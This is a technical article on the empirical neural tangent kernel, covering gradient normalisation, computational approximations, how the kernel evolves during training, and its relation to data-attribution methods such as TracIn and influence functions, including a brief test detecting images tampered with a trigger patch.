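For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classifiers and language models, $\delta$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, no entry of $\delta$ exceeds 0.01 in size. Using a token's log-probability as the output does not avoid this. A language model's loss on a token is minus that log-probability, so the two gradients differ only in sign. The gradient of the difference between two candidate tokens' logits does not shrink in this way.

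Engel and colleagues also object that loss gradients require a label, which new inputs often lack. Loss gradients are still the natural choice for data attribution, where the goal is to learn how a training step on one example changed the loss on another. The output gradient is the better starting point for studying shared mechanisms because it doesn't mix the network's computation with its mistakes.

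### Normalising, and choosing the layers

The raw kernel value grows with the gradient lengths, so an input with an unusually long gradient can look similar to almost everything. This happens with loss gradients from language models. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraSS* that raw scores often pick out error messages, character codes and repeated words, and they filtered out such texts before judging their results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scale each gradient to length 1 to keep such outliers from dominating.

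In Engel and colleagues' ranking test, normalising the trace kernel raised its correlation from 0.66 to 0.78 on ResNet18 and from about 0.5 to 0.81 on BERT. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit was a closer match to the network's confidence on individual inputs. The raw value is still the right one for predicting how far an update will move an output.

A normalised kernel value needs to be compared with the typical value between different inputs. In *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, Shukla (2025) measured the effective rank of the trace kernel, which is how evenly the kernel spreads over its leading directions, in two untrained image networks on CIFAR-10. It was between 1.0 and 1.3, so one direction accounts for almost all of the kernel. An effective rank of 1.14 implies that the typical kernel value between two different images is about 0.9 times the average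 value of an image with itself, so a normalised value of 0.9 in such a network would not indicate similarity. Shukla studied only kernels at initialisation, and the baseline for a kernel computed after training has to come from the trained network.

The choice of layers matters in much the same way as the choice of scale. The kernel is a sum over layers, and each layer's cosine is weighted by the product of the two inputs' gradient lengths at that layer. Suppose both inputs have gradients of length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of 0.2, and gradients of length 1 in another, with a cosine of 0.95. The cosine over both layers is (20 + 0.95)/101, or about 0.21, so the second layer has almost no effect.

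The imbalance can be larger than that in real networks. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* reports that in a one-layer transformer without normalisation layers, the kernels of different weight matrices differed by orders of magnitude and the largest one dominated the total. The paper therefore analyses each matrix separately. In Gemma-3-270M it uses only one weight matrix from each of the 18 blocks. Another option is to take an unweighted average of the layers' cosines, but this counts layers that hardly affect the output as much as the rest.

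Restricting the kernel to the last layer takes less computation but can lose a great deal of information. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) computes gradients only for the last layer to save memory. If the output layer is linear, its output gradients contribute only activation similarity, as shown in the previous section, so the kernel omits how the earlier layers produced those activations.

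Engel and colleagues tested both versions as detectors of tampered data. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and gave those images a false label. They flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images were. With the all-parameter trace kernel, they found all of the tampered images, and 99.99% of the images they flagged had been tampered with. With last-layer activations, they found about half of the tampered images, and only 1.65% of the images they flagged had been tampered with. They suggest that the final activations lose the differences between images that the network assigns to the same class.

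### What the computation costs

Comparing two inputs on one output is easy. It takes two gradients, and for a model with 100 million parameters these occupy 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The cost comes from doing this for many inputs and outputs. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* gives the example of 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 classes. Storing all the gradients takes

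$$1{,}000 \times 100{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 4\ \text{bytes} = 40{,}000\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

The flattened kernel would take only 40 gigabytes, so the gradients are the bottleneck here. With a single output, the gradients would take 400 gigabytes.

The kernel matrix is also a problem for large datasets because its size grows with the square of the number of inputs. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that even a naive single-output kernel for ResNet50 on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet needs at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and 1.69 × 10¹² stored entries. Engel and colleagues needed 389 hours on one GPU to compute the trace kernel of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, although they consider their layer-by-layer implementation suboptimal.

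The ways of reducing this cost shrink different things. Some compute fewer outputs, some store shorter gradients, and some avoid storing gradients at all.

### Computing one output instead of all

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, justify replacing the matrix for each pair by a single number times the identity matrix. The number comes from one logit, or from the sum of all logits divided by $\sqrt{C}$. The argument starts from an untrained network, where each logit is a weighted sum of the same last hidden activations, with independent random weights:

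1. The weights for all classes come from the same distribution, so the diagonal entries of the matrix are all about equal.
2. The weights for different classes are independent, so the off-diagonal entries average out to about zero.
3. One gradient per input is therefore enough to estimate the whole matrix.

For fully connected ReLU networks at initialization, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the approximation's relative error shrinks, with high probability, at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the approximation cuts the memory for the kernel from more than 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes.

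The proof does not cover trained networks, whose matrices were far from diagonal in the experiments. After training, the approximation had also drifted away from the true kernel. Yet when Mohamadi and colleagues used each kernel to predict labels, the difference between the predictions almost vanished after 50 passes through the data, which they could not explain. The approximation can therefore predict well over a dataset despite large errors in the kernel, so good predictions do not justify using it to judge a particular pair in a trained network.

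*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, also from 2025, computes the kernel from one randomly initialised output head. This is closer to the theory, since the central lemma of Mohamadi and colleagues requires only the last layer to be random and allows any network below it. But a kernel computed with a random head leaves out how the trained network turns its last activations into decisions.

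Shukla estimates the trace without computing a gradient for every class. The method draws a random sign for each output, sums the signed outputs, and takes the inner product of that sum's gradients on the two inputs. Averaged over all possible signs, the result is exactly the trace, because the off-diagonal entries appear with either sign equally often and cancel. In the example above, equal signs give 4 for E and F and opposite signs give 0, which averages to the correct trace of 2. Using the sum of logits is the same as always drawing equal signs. The average also equals the trace for trained networks, but a single draw can be far from it. Shukla used 16 draws per pair.

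### Random projection

Random projection uses every parameter but stores a much shorter vector for each gradient. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which has $k$ rows and one column per parameter, and scales the result by $1/\sqrt{k}$. Inner products of the resulting $k$-dimensional vectors approximate inner products of the full gradients.

The guarantee is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. In the version that *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) states for $n$ vectors of length at most 1, all inner products are correct to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, if

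$$k \ge \frac{12\ln n}{\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3}.$$

Projecting 1,000 normalised gradients with an error $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.1 requires about 9,200 dimensions, however many parameters the network has. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 840,000. The lemma bounds the error for the worst pair. The typical error is much smaller, roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ dimensions, or about 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. For raw gradients, the error bound is $\varepsilon$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths, as *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) states. Small cosines between long gradients are therefore the least reliable values.

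Engel and colleagues projected to 10,240 dimensions, which cut the computation time for ResNet18 from 389 hours to 1.12 hours with the trace and to 7.4 minutes with the sum of logits. Projecting the trace kernel lowered its rank correlation with the network only from 0.78 to 0.74 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.80 on BERT. Replacing the trace with the sum of logits reduced accuracy on ResNet18 far more than the projection did.

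For large language models, the projection matrix becomes too big. With 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, it would have about 33 trillion entries. *Select or Project?* (2026) projects each weight matrix separately, with dimensions in proportion to its parameter count, and joins the results. LoGra uses the factorisation from the previous section. It projects the incoming activations $a$ and the backpropagated signal $d$ separately and multiplies the projected vectors, so it never builds the layer's full gradient. With 64 dimensions for each factor, a common choice, the typical error in each factor's cosine is about 0.12, which makes the product noisier for a single pair of tokens than a full projection to 4,096 dimensions.

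Hu and colleagues made this faster by keeping only a random selection of the entries of $a$ and $d$, multiplying those, and then applying a sparse projection. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method compressed about 73,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. Computing and storing the gradients became only about 17% faster overall, because compression is a small part of the work.

Keeping a random selection of gradient entries, with no projection afterwards, predicted the effects of retraining about as well as sparse projection did on a small GPT-2 model. On a music model, it scored only 0.15, while sparse projection scored 0.39. Dropping gradient entries can therefore lose information that a projection of the same size preserves.

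Almost all of this work on language models compresses loss gradients, partly because the loss needs only one backward pass, while separate logits would need one for each word in the vocabulary. Data-attribution methods such as TRAK popularized the technique. Many of these methods also insert an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients, a case the plain lemma does not cover. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of dimensions this case requires and identifies an extra error for test gradients that point partly outside the directions the curvature matrix covers.

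### Multiplying by the kernel without storing it

Write $J$ for the table of all output gradients, with one row for each combination of input and output. The flattened kernel is then $JJ^\top$. Standard software can multiply this matrix by a list of numbers $v$ without building either $J$ or the kernel:

1. A backward pass computes $J^\top v$, which is the gradient of the sum of all outputs weighted by $v$. The result is a single direction in parameter space.
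2. A Jacobian-vector product computes how fast every output changes when the parameters move in that direction. The result is $JJ^\top v$.

Lanczos iteration uses such products to find the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which are the strongest patterns of similarity across the dataset. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the kernel, and removes from each result whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. The eigenvectors of a small matrix built from these steps give approximate eigenvectors of the full kernel. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* uses $2k$ products for the top $k$ eigenvectors and gives no error bound. The method generally finds large, well-separated eigenvalues faster than closely spaced ones. One more product can check a candidate eigenvector of length 1. If multiplying it by the kernel gives $\lambda$ times the vector plus a remainder of length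 $r$, a true eigenvalue lies within $r$ of $\lambda$.

The paper also avoids computing the kernel over the full vocabulary. In Gemma-3-270M, a fixed matrix turns 640 final activations into 262,144 logits, so the gradients of the activations determine the gradients of the logits for all parameters before that matrix. Lanczos iteration on a suitably rescaled kernel of the activations gives the same eigenvalues as the kernel of the logits, with about 400 times fewer entries per input and no approximation beyond that of Lanczos itself.

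The software package that accompanies *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) offers similar tools, including randomised estimates of the trace and the leading directions. These estimates get worse when the kernel is not concentrated in a few directions. Mahowald and colleagues also rely on this concentration. They replace the dataset with a synthetic one that has 20 to 100 times fewer inputs, whose gradients span nearly the same space. Combined with projection, this cuts time and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000. The error depends on how much of the real gradients lies outside that space, so the approximation is most likely to fail for an unusual input, whose gradient few others share.

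These approximations are unnecessary for finding which inputs a trained network treats like one particular input. If $v$ is 1 for that input and the chosen output, and 0 everywhere else, then $JJ^\top v$ gives the input's exact kernel values with every other input. This takes one backward pass for the chosen input and one Jacobian-vector product for each of the others, and the only gradient in memory is that of the chosen input. Normalising the values also requires the length of every other gradient, but one can compute each gradient in turn, record its length and discard it.

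## How does the kernel change as the network learns?

Every method in the previous section computes the kernel at one setting of the parameters. Training changes the parameters, so the kernel's value for the same two inputs differs between saved checkpoints of the network. In ordinary image networks, the kernel changes fastest during the first few passes through the data. Its values can grow more than a hundredfold. They also come to depend on the labels as well as on how much the inputs overlap, so a high value after training is not evidence of the same thing as a high value before it.

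### Kernel distance and kernel velocity

To compare two checkpoints, one computes the kernel for the same set of inputs at each, which gives two tables of numbers, $K$ and $K'$. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the kernel distance between them as

$$S = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KK'^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK^{\top})}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K'K'^{\top})}}.$$

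The fraction is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list. The distance is 0 when one table is a positive multiple of the other, so multiplying every entry by the same positive number does not count as change. Kernel velocity is the distance between two nearby checkpoints divided by the training time between them. Fort and colleagues used checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

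Both measures summarise a whole dataset, so they can hide large changes for a few inputs. In a table for 1,000 inputs, each input is involved in only about 0.2% of the entries.

### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel velocity started high, fell within two to three epochs and then stayed low but nonzero. The standard training recipe lowers the learning rate partway through, which could slow the kernel by itself, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 run with a constant rate and found the same pattern. The set of ReLUs active on each input also changed quickly at first and slowly afterwards, as one would expect if the kernel depends heavily on which active units two inputs share. In networks that grok, meaning they generalise long after they fit the training data, the kernel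 can instead change late in training.

They also copied the network at various epochs and trained each copy on the data in a different random order. The earlier they made the copies, the more the copies' final kernels differed. The final kernel therefore depends partly on chance events early in training, so a kernel value measured in one network may not hold in another with the same architecture and data.

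Fort and colleagues also tested how useful the kernel is at each stage of training. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its first-order expansion at that point, and continued training only this linear model. The linear model's gradients are constant, so it keeps the kernel from the epoch of the switch. Switching after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network for all 200. Some of this gain comes from the predictions the network had already learned before the switch, rather than from the kernel.

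Making the network wider does not always keep the kernel fixed. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) computed the kernel on 25 random CIFAR-10 images before and after training, for several architectures and many widths. In wide convolutional networks without skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), the kernel's values changed a great deal, but almost all of the change was a rescaling, and the values before and after training were highly correlated.

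In Wide ResNets, the correlation fell as width increased, the opposite of what the infinite-width theory predicts. When Goldblum and colleagues removed either skip connections or batch normalisation, which standardises activations across a batch, the correlation was about the same at all widths. Twenty-five images is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to substitute the initial kernel for the after kernel just because a network is wide.

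Hidden activations can change even when the kernel stays nearly constant. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that the total change across the last hidden layer of very wide ReLU networks does not vanish as width increases.

### What the after kernel responds to

The name "after kernel" comes from *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021). Long tested kernels without relying on the network's own predictions, by training a support vector machine (SVM) from scratch on each one. The SVM uses only the kernel values and the labels to find the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin.

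Long trained networks to tell 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Two of the networks, a convolutional network and a fully connected network with four hidden layers, had about 100,000 parameters each. The third was a convolutional network ten times larger. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

The after kernel gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was less room for improvement. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For much of training, the SVM was more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, although the network generally caught up by the end. The gradients therefore contained information that separated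 the classes before the network's output fully reflected it.

Long also modified images and measured the cosine between the gradients of the original and the modified copy. This cosine is the normalised kernel, and because the differences between the two images are known exactly, the comparison is a fairly direct test of what a high value means. One modification swapped the top left and bottom right quarters of the image, which leaves most local strokes and textures intact but breaks up the overall arrangement.

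In the convolutional networks, the cosine between the original and the swapped image started high and fell during training. The high starting value makes sense because a convolutional kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, so moving patches around barely changes the cosine. After training, the kernel depended more on the arrangement of the whole image.

In the fully connected network, by contrast, the cosine for swapped images was lowest before training, jumped after one epoch and then declined slowly. Long suggests that the random features of an untrained, fully connected network act like a hash of the pixels, so any large rearrangement produces unrelated features. The jump and later decline are consistent with the network learning local features first and global ones afterwards.

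The other modifications were shifts by one pixel, slight zooms and rotations by about 14 degrees, none of which should change the label. The cosines rose sharply after one epoch and then declined, but most ended above their starting values. In the convolutional network trained on cats and dogs, however, the cosine for rotated images ended far below its starting value.

Training on randomly shifted and rotated copies improved accuracy but tended not to raise these cosines. So a network can get better at labelling shifted images without its gradients on the original and shifted versions becoming more similar. Long also found that larger learning rates produced more accurate kernels at the same training loss, but the paper is inconsistent about whether larger rates raised or lowered the cosines for these small modifications.

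Before training, the similarity between two inputs' activations at the last hidden layer approximated the whole kernel well. After training, it still did for the convolutional networks on digits. For the fully connected network and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the kernel differed considerably from this approximation.

### Alignment with the labels

The SVM results suggest that training brings the kernel closer to the labels. Kernel alignment measures this directly. For two classes labelled 1 and -1, with the labels collected in a list $y$, it is

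$$A = \frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The numerator adds the kernel value of every pair with the same label and subtracts the value of every pair with different labels.

Suppose there are two images in each class and every image has a kernel value of 1 with itself. If all the other values are 0.9, the alignment is 0.03. If the values between classes fall to 0.1 and the values within classes stay at 0.9, the alignment rises to 0.63. Two images of the same class have a value of 0.9 in both cases, but this value distinguishes them from two images of different classes only in the second case.

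*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) tracked a centred version of this measure, which first subtracts the average gradient, in a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The alignment rose throughout training and exceeded 0.5 in several middle layers. The kernel's average eigenvalue also grew more than a hundredfold by the time the network classified every training image correctly. This average is proportional to the average squared length of the centred gradients, so their typical length grew more than tenfold.

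The growth was uneven. The kernel's effective rank fell below 10% of its initial value early in training, and 40 of its 1,000 directions came to account for more than 70% of its total. Shukla found an effective rank of about 1 in untrained networks, which could not fall that far, but Shukla used the trace kernel, whereas Baratin and colleagues kept the ten outputs separate and subtracted the average gradient.

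Gradient descent learns along each of the kernel's eigenvectors at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. Once the eigenvalues grow for eigenvectors that match the labels, the network fits those labels faster.

The kernel aligned better with some labels than with others. When Baratin and colleagues gave many of the training images random labels, the kernel aligned much better with the true labels of test images than with the corrupted labels of training images. In another experiment, they added 1,000 hard examples, either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters, to 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits. Alignment rose faster and further for the ordinary digits than for the hard examples. At a given checkpoint, kernel values may therefore reflect the labels well for typical inputs but poorly for unusual ones.

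### Alignment before the loss falls

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out how alignment arises in a case simple enough to solve. Their network has two linear layers, $f(x) = a^\top W x$, and starts from very small random weights. The data are whitened, which means rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction, and the correct output is proportional to $\beta\cdot x$ for some direction $\beta$ of length 1. The kernel of this network is

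$$K(x,x') = x^\top W^\top W x' + \lVert a\rVert^2\, x\cdot x'.$$

At the start, $W$ has no preferred direction and the kernel is roughly proportional to the input overlap $x\cdot x'$. The weights then turn towards $\beta$ while they are still small, and the kernel becomes proportional to

$$x\cdot x' + (\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x').$$

The second term is the product of the two correct outputs, up to scale. If $\beta$ = (1, 0), the input (1, 1) has the same correct output as (1, -1) and the opposite output to (-1, 1). It is at right angles to both, so both cosines start at about 0. After alignment they are 1/3 and -1/3, respectively.

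The trained network applies the same weighted sum, $\beta\cdot x$, to every input, so this difference doesn't indicate different mechanisms. The cosines differ because changing the weights along $\beta$ moves two outputs in the same direction if they have the same sign and in opposite directions if they don't.

Atanasov and colleagues call this effect silent alignment because the loss has hardly changed when it happens. In a second phase, the weights grow, the loss falls and the kernel changes only in scale. The time needed for alignment does not depend on the initial size of the weights, but the second phase starts later when the initial weights are smaller, so small initial weights separate the two phases.

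The effect also appeared in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The alignment levelled off around time 50, and the loss began to fall around time 300. Without whitening, the kernel's pattern has to keep changing while the loss falls, and the phases overlap.

Networks that learn several features may repeat the sequence. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes two-layer networks with small initial weights in which the loss alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. On each plateau, inactive neurons turn towards the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet fit. Because the inactive neurons are small, their direction changes faster than their size. The loss drops when one of them grows large. Each new feature would then change the kernel's pattern again.

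### Class blocks

Late in training, the alignment is visible in the table of kernel values. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the normalised kernel for 100 images, ten from each class. Before training, the values showed no clear separation between classes. After training, they were high within each class and close to zero between classes, so the table had ten blocks of high values along its diagonal.

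Part of this pattern can come from the last layer. In classifiers trained for a long time, the last hidden activations of images in the same class tend to gather around a single point, a phenomenon called neural collapse. The output layer contributes the activation similarity $a\cdot a'$ to the kernel, so after a complete collapse it contributes the same amount for every pair within a class, however the earlier layers produced the activations. Two photographs that the network labels "dog" for different reasons could therefore belong to the same block. Differences between values within a block are more useful for finding separate mechanisms than the contrast between blocks.

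The blocks depend on which classes the network has learned. Guo and colleagues trained a network only on the digits 0 to 4 and mapped its gradients in two dimensions. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 did not, even though people can tell them apart just as easily. In another test, a network trained on all ten digits but no letters gave uniformly low kernel values between digits and letters.

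Guo and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on two functions of a single number: a sine curve and a square wave that jumps between -1 and 1 at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For the sine curve, inputs close to each other had high kernel values. For the square wave, two close inputs near a jump could have a low kernel value. They take this as evidence that the kernel captures similarity relevant to the task. But they show these two kernels only at the end of training, so we can't tell what training changed and what was there at the start.

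### Do neighbours stay in the same order?

Because the kernel grows during training, raw values from different checkpoints aren't comparable. Normalising fixes this, but the order of an input's neighbours may also change. Ren assumes that this order mostly stays the same, so that if an update on one example affects a second example more than it affects a third example, it usually still does later in training. This is much weaker than assuming the lazy regime, in which the kernel values themselves stay fixed.

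Ren checked the assumption on MNIST over 1,000 epochs, using the average size of the kernel matrix for each pair of digit classes. The first 30 epochs were messy. After that, the sizes still changed considerably, but their order was fairly stable. For example, 4 and 9 remained strongly linked, as did 5 and 8.

This supports the assumption for classes after the early phase, but it is weak evidence about individual inputs, because an average over many pairs can stay steady while the order of those pairs changes. Ren's measure of size also ignores the signs of the matrix entries and increases with gradient length, so a stable order of sizes does not guarantee a stable order of cosines.

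There is some evidence that training changes which inputs are most similar to a given input under the kernel. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points in a disc inside it. For each of several chosen points, they found the 100 training points with the highest normalised kernel values before training, at epoch 200 and at the end. The share of these neighbours with the same label as the chosen point grew until they were the majority, so some of the original neighbours must have been replaced.

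The two results are compatible, since Ren's order settles only after the first 30 epochs and concerns whole classes. In silent alignment, the assumption holds exactly for individual inputs, because every kernel value grows by the same factor after the first phase. This is not guaranteed on ordinary data. Fort and colleagues used a distance that ignores scale, so the slow drift they measured is a change in the kernel's pattern, but it does not show whether the ranking of neighbours changes. Comparing nearest neighbours at two late checkpoints would show this for a particular network.

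The meaning of a high value also changes. Before training, it reflects the architecture and the overlap between the inputs, such as shared pixels in a fully connected network or shared patches in a convolutional one. After training, it also reflects the labels and the features the network has learned to use. Input overlap still contributes, as the first term in the formula for the linear network shows. A high after-kernel value can therefore come from similar inputs, a shared label, a shared learned feature or a combination of these.

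### Adding up the whole of training

Each training step changes the output on an input $x$ according to the kernel at that moment. Adding up the steps gives an exact account of how the final prediction arose. Guo and colleagues credit this identity to Domingos, who published it in 2020, and its proof is short. Let $\delta_i(t)$ be the output error on training example $i$ at time $t$, which for half the squared difference is the output minus the label. By the formula for a single update in the first section, a small step on example $i$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $-\delta_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)$, where $K_t$ is the current kernel. If gradient descent takes very small steps on the average loss over $N$ examples, adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time $T$ gives

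$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^T \delta_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

The integral of the kernel over training, $\int_0^T K_t(x,x')\,dt$, is called the path kernel. The error is also inside the formula's integral and changes during training as the kernel does, so the formula can't be written in terms of the path kernel alone.

A small example shows why no single checkpoint can replace the sum. Suppose the outputs on two training examples, P and Q, always fall short of their labels by the same amount. The table lists this error at three stages of training, and how much each example raises the output on $x$. It leaves out the learning rate and the number of examples, which affect P and Q equally.

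| Stage | Shortfall | Kernel of $x$ and P | Kernel of $x$ and Q | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 1.40 | 2.55 |

Q is four times as similar to $x$ as P is under the early kernel, but P is eight times as similar as Q under the late kernel. Over all of training, Q contributed about 1.8 times as much as P, a ratio that neither kernel gives. The network's errors are usually largest early in training, when the kernel is also changing fastest, so the final kernel can be a particularly poor guide to which training examples produced a prediction.

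A single kernel can predict what the network learns if the kernel's pattern stays fixed while the errors shrink. In the lazy regime, the initial kernel is enough because it never changes. After silent alignment, the final kernel is enough because the kernel grows by a common factor, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. On whitened MNIST digits, Atanasov and colleagues found that a standard kernel method closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images when it used the final kernel, but not when it used the initial one. On data that were not whitened, the network's output deviated from the final-kernel prediction.

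In the work of Fort and colleagues and of Long, models built on a late kernel matched the network's test error. This does not show that a late kernel is enough more generally, since two models can make equally few mistakes while relying on different training examples. Atanasov and colleagues also point out that Domingos's formula is not a kernel method in the usual sense. The weight that multiplies the path kernel depends on the input $x$, whereas an ordinary kernel method gives each training example one fixed weight for all predictions.

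Real training uses random batches and finite steps, which the identity does not cover. Guo and colleagues proved versions for several common training methods. With plain random batches, the identity holds for the expected output, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum carries each example's contribution into later steps with a decaying weight. Adam scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, so the similarity that governs a step is a weighted inner product rather than the eNTK. These proofs assume smooth networks, which excludes networks with ReLUs.

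The path formula describes how training produced a prediction, and it can give a large role to an example that was similar to $x$ only in the first few epochs. The after kernel is more relevant to the mechanism that the finished network uses, because it depends only on the final parameters. Tracing predictions back to training data calls for the path formula's sum over training. Storing the kernel at every step is impractical, so methods such as TracIn estimate this sum from a few saved checkpoints.

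## How do data-attribution methods use gradient similarity?

TracIn belongs to a family of methods that score each training example by comparing its gradient with the gradient for the output one wants to explain. Most of these scores have the form

$$g(x)^\top M\,g(x').$$

Here $x$ is the input whose output needs explaining, $x'$ is a training example, and $g$ is a gradient of the loss or of an output. The matrix $M$ weights the directions in parameter space. If $g$ is the output gradient and $M$ is the identity matrix, the score is the eNTK. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi et al., 2020) rewrites several of these scores as dot products of the transformed gradients $M^{1/2}g$. Each choice of $M$ therefore gives a different kernel on the same gradients.

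### TracIn: adding up training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the influence of a training example $x'$ on an input $x$ as the total fall in the loss on $x$ over the training steps that used $x'$. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on $x$ during training.

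Measuring this directly would require choosing $x$ before training starts. TracIn instead uses a first-order approximation at $k$ saved checkpoints, with learning rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_k$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(x').$$

Here $M$ is the identity and $g$ is the loss gradient. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimates for single steps correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoint matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint, because loss gradients become very small once the loss levels off.

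The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most plausible wrong class, trained a network, and ranked the training images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while two rival methods found less than half. TracIn computes an image's influence on itself from the inner product of its loss gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. The test shows that wrongly labelled images have long loss gradients, but it provides no evidence about inner products between different images.

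### Influence functions: leaving an example out

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the loss on $x$ would change if $x'$ had been missing from the training set. Retraining the network without each example in turn is too slow, so they adapted an approximation from statistics.

At the minimum of the training loss, the loss gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing $x'$ upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining examples restore it. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, a small shift is enough. In a flat direction, the parameters move much further. With $n$ training examples, the loss on $x$ rises by approximately

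$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x').$$

Here $M$ is the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. They tested the formula with logistic regression on MNIST, using one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects. The predictions closely matched the changes they measured by removing each image and retraining.

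The derivation of influence functions assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and parameters at its minimum. Deep networks meet neither condition, and Pruthi and colleagues argue that practitioners rarely train them close enough to a minimum for the formula to be reliable. Bayesian influence functions avoid computing the inverse Hessian by measuring how losses vary together when the parameters change randomly.

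### When all gradients share a large component

To see what the inverse matrix does, suppose a network has two parameters and four training examples. Two of the examples, called U, have the gradient (10, 1), and the other two, called V, have the gradient (10, -1). The gradient on $x$ is (10, 2). All five gradients have the same large first component and differ only in the small second one.

For $M$, take the inverse of the Gram matrix, which is the sum of $g(x')g(x')^\top$ over the training set. Under squared loss it plays the role of the Hessian for a linear model. In this example it is

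$$\begin{pmatrix}400 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1/400 & 0\\ 0 & 1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Training example | Inner product with $x$ | Cosine with $x$ | Score with $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 + 2 = 102 | 0.995 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| V | 100 - 2 = 98 | 0.96 | 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25 |

Both kinds of example score as very similar to $x$ under the plain inner product and the cosine. With $M$, the shared component contributes only 0.25, and the score for V becomes negative. All four training examples constrain the parameters along the first direction, so removing one would barely move them in that direction. The constraint along the second direction is 100 times weaker.

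Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to separate the digits 1 and 7. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product. When influence was calculated without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, but including it showed that many training 7s were harmful.

The inverse matrix doesn't correct an error in the kernel, because a small parameter step that raises the output on $x$ would raise the outputs on U and V by nearly the same amount. $M$ shrinks a shared component whether it is uninteresting, such as an output bias, or a mechanism that every input uses. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* looks for learned features in the kernel's leading directions, which the inverse Hessian suppresses, and notes that its results therefore have no direct technical relation to influence functions.

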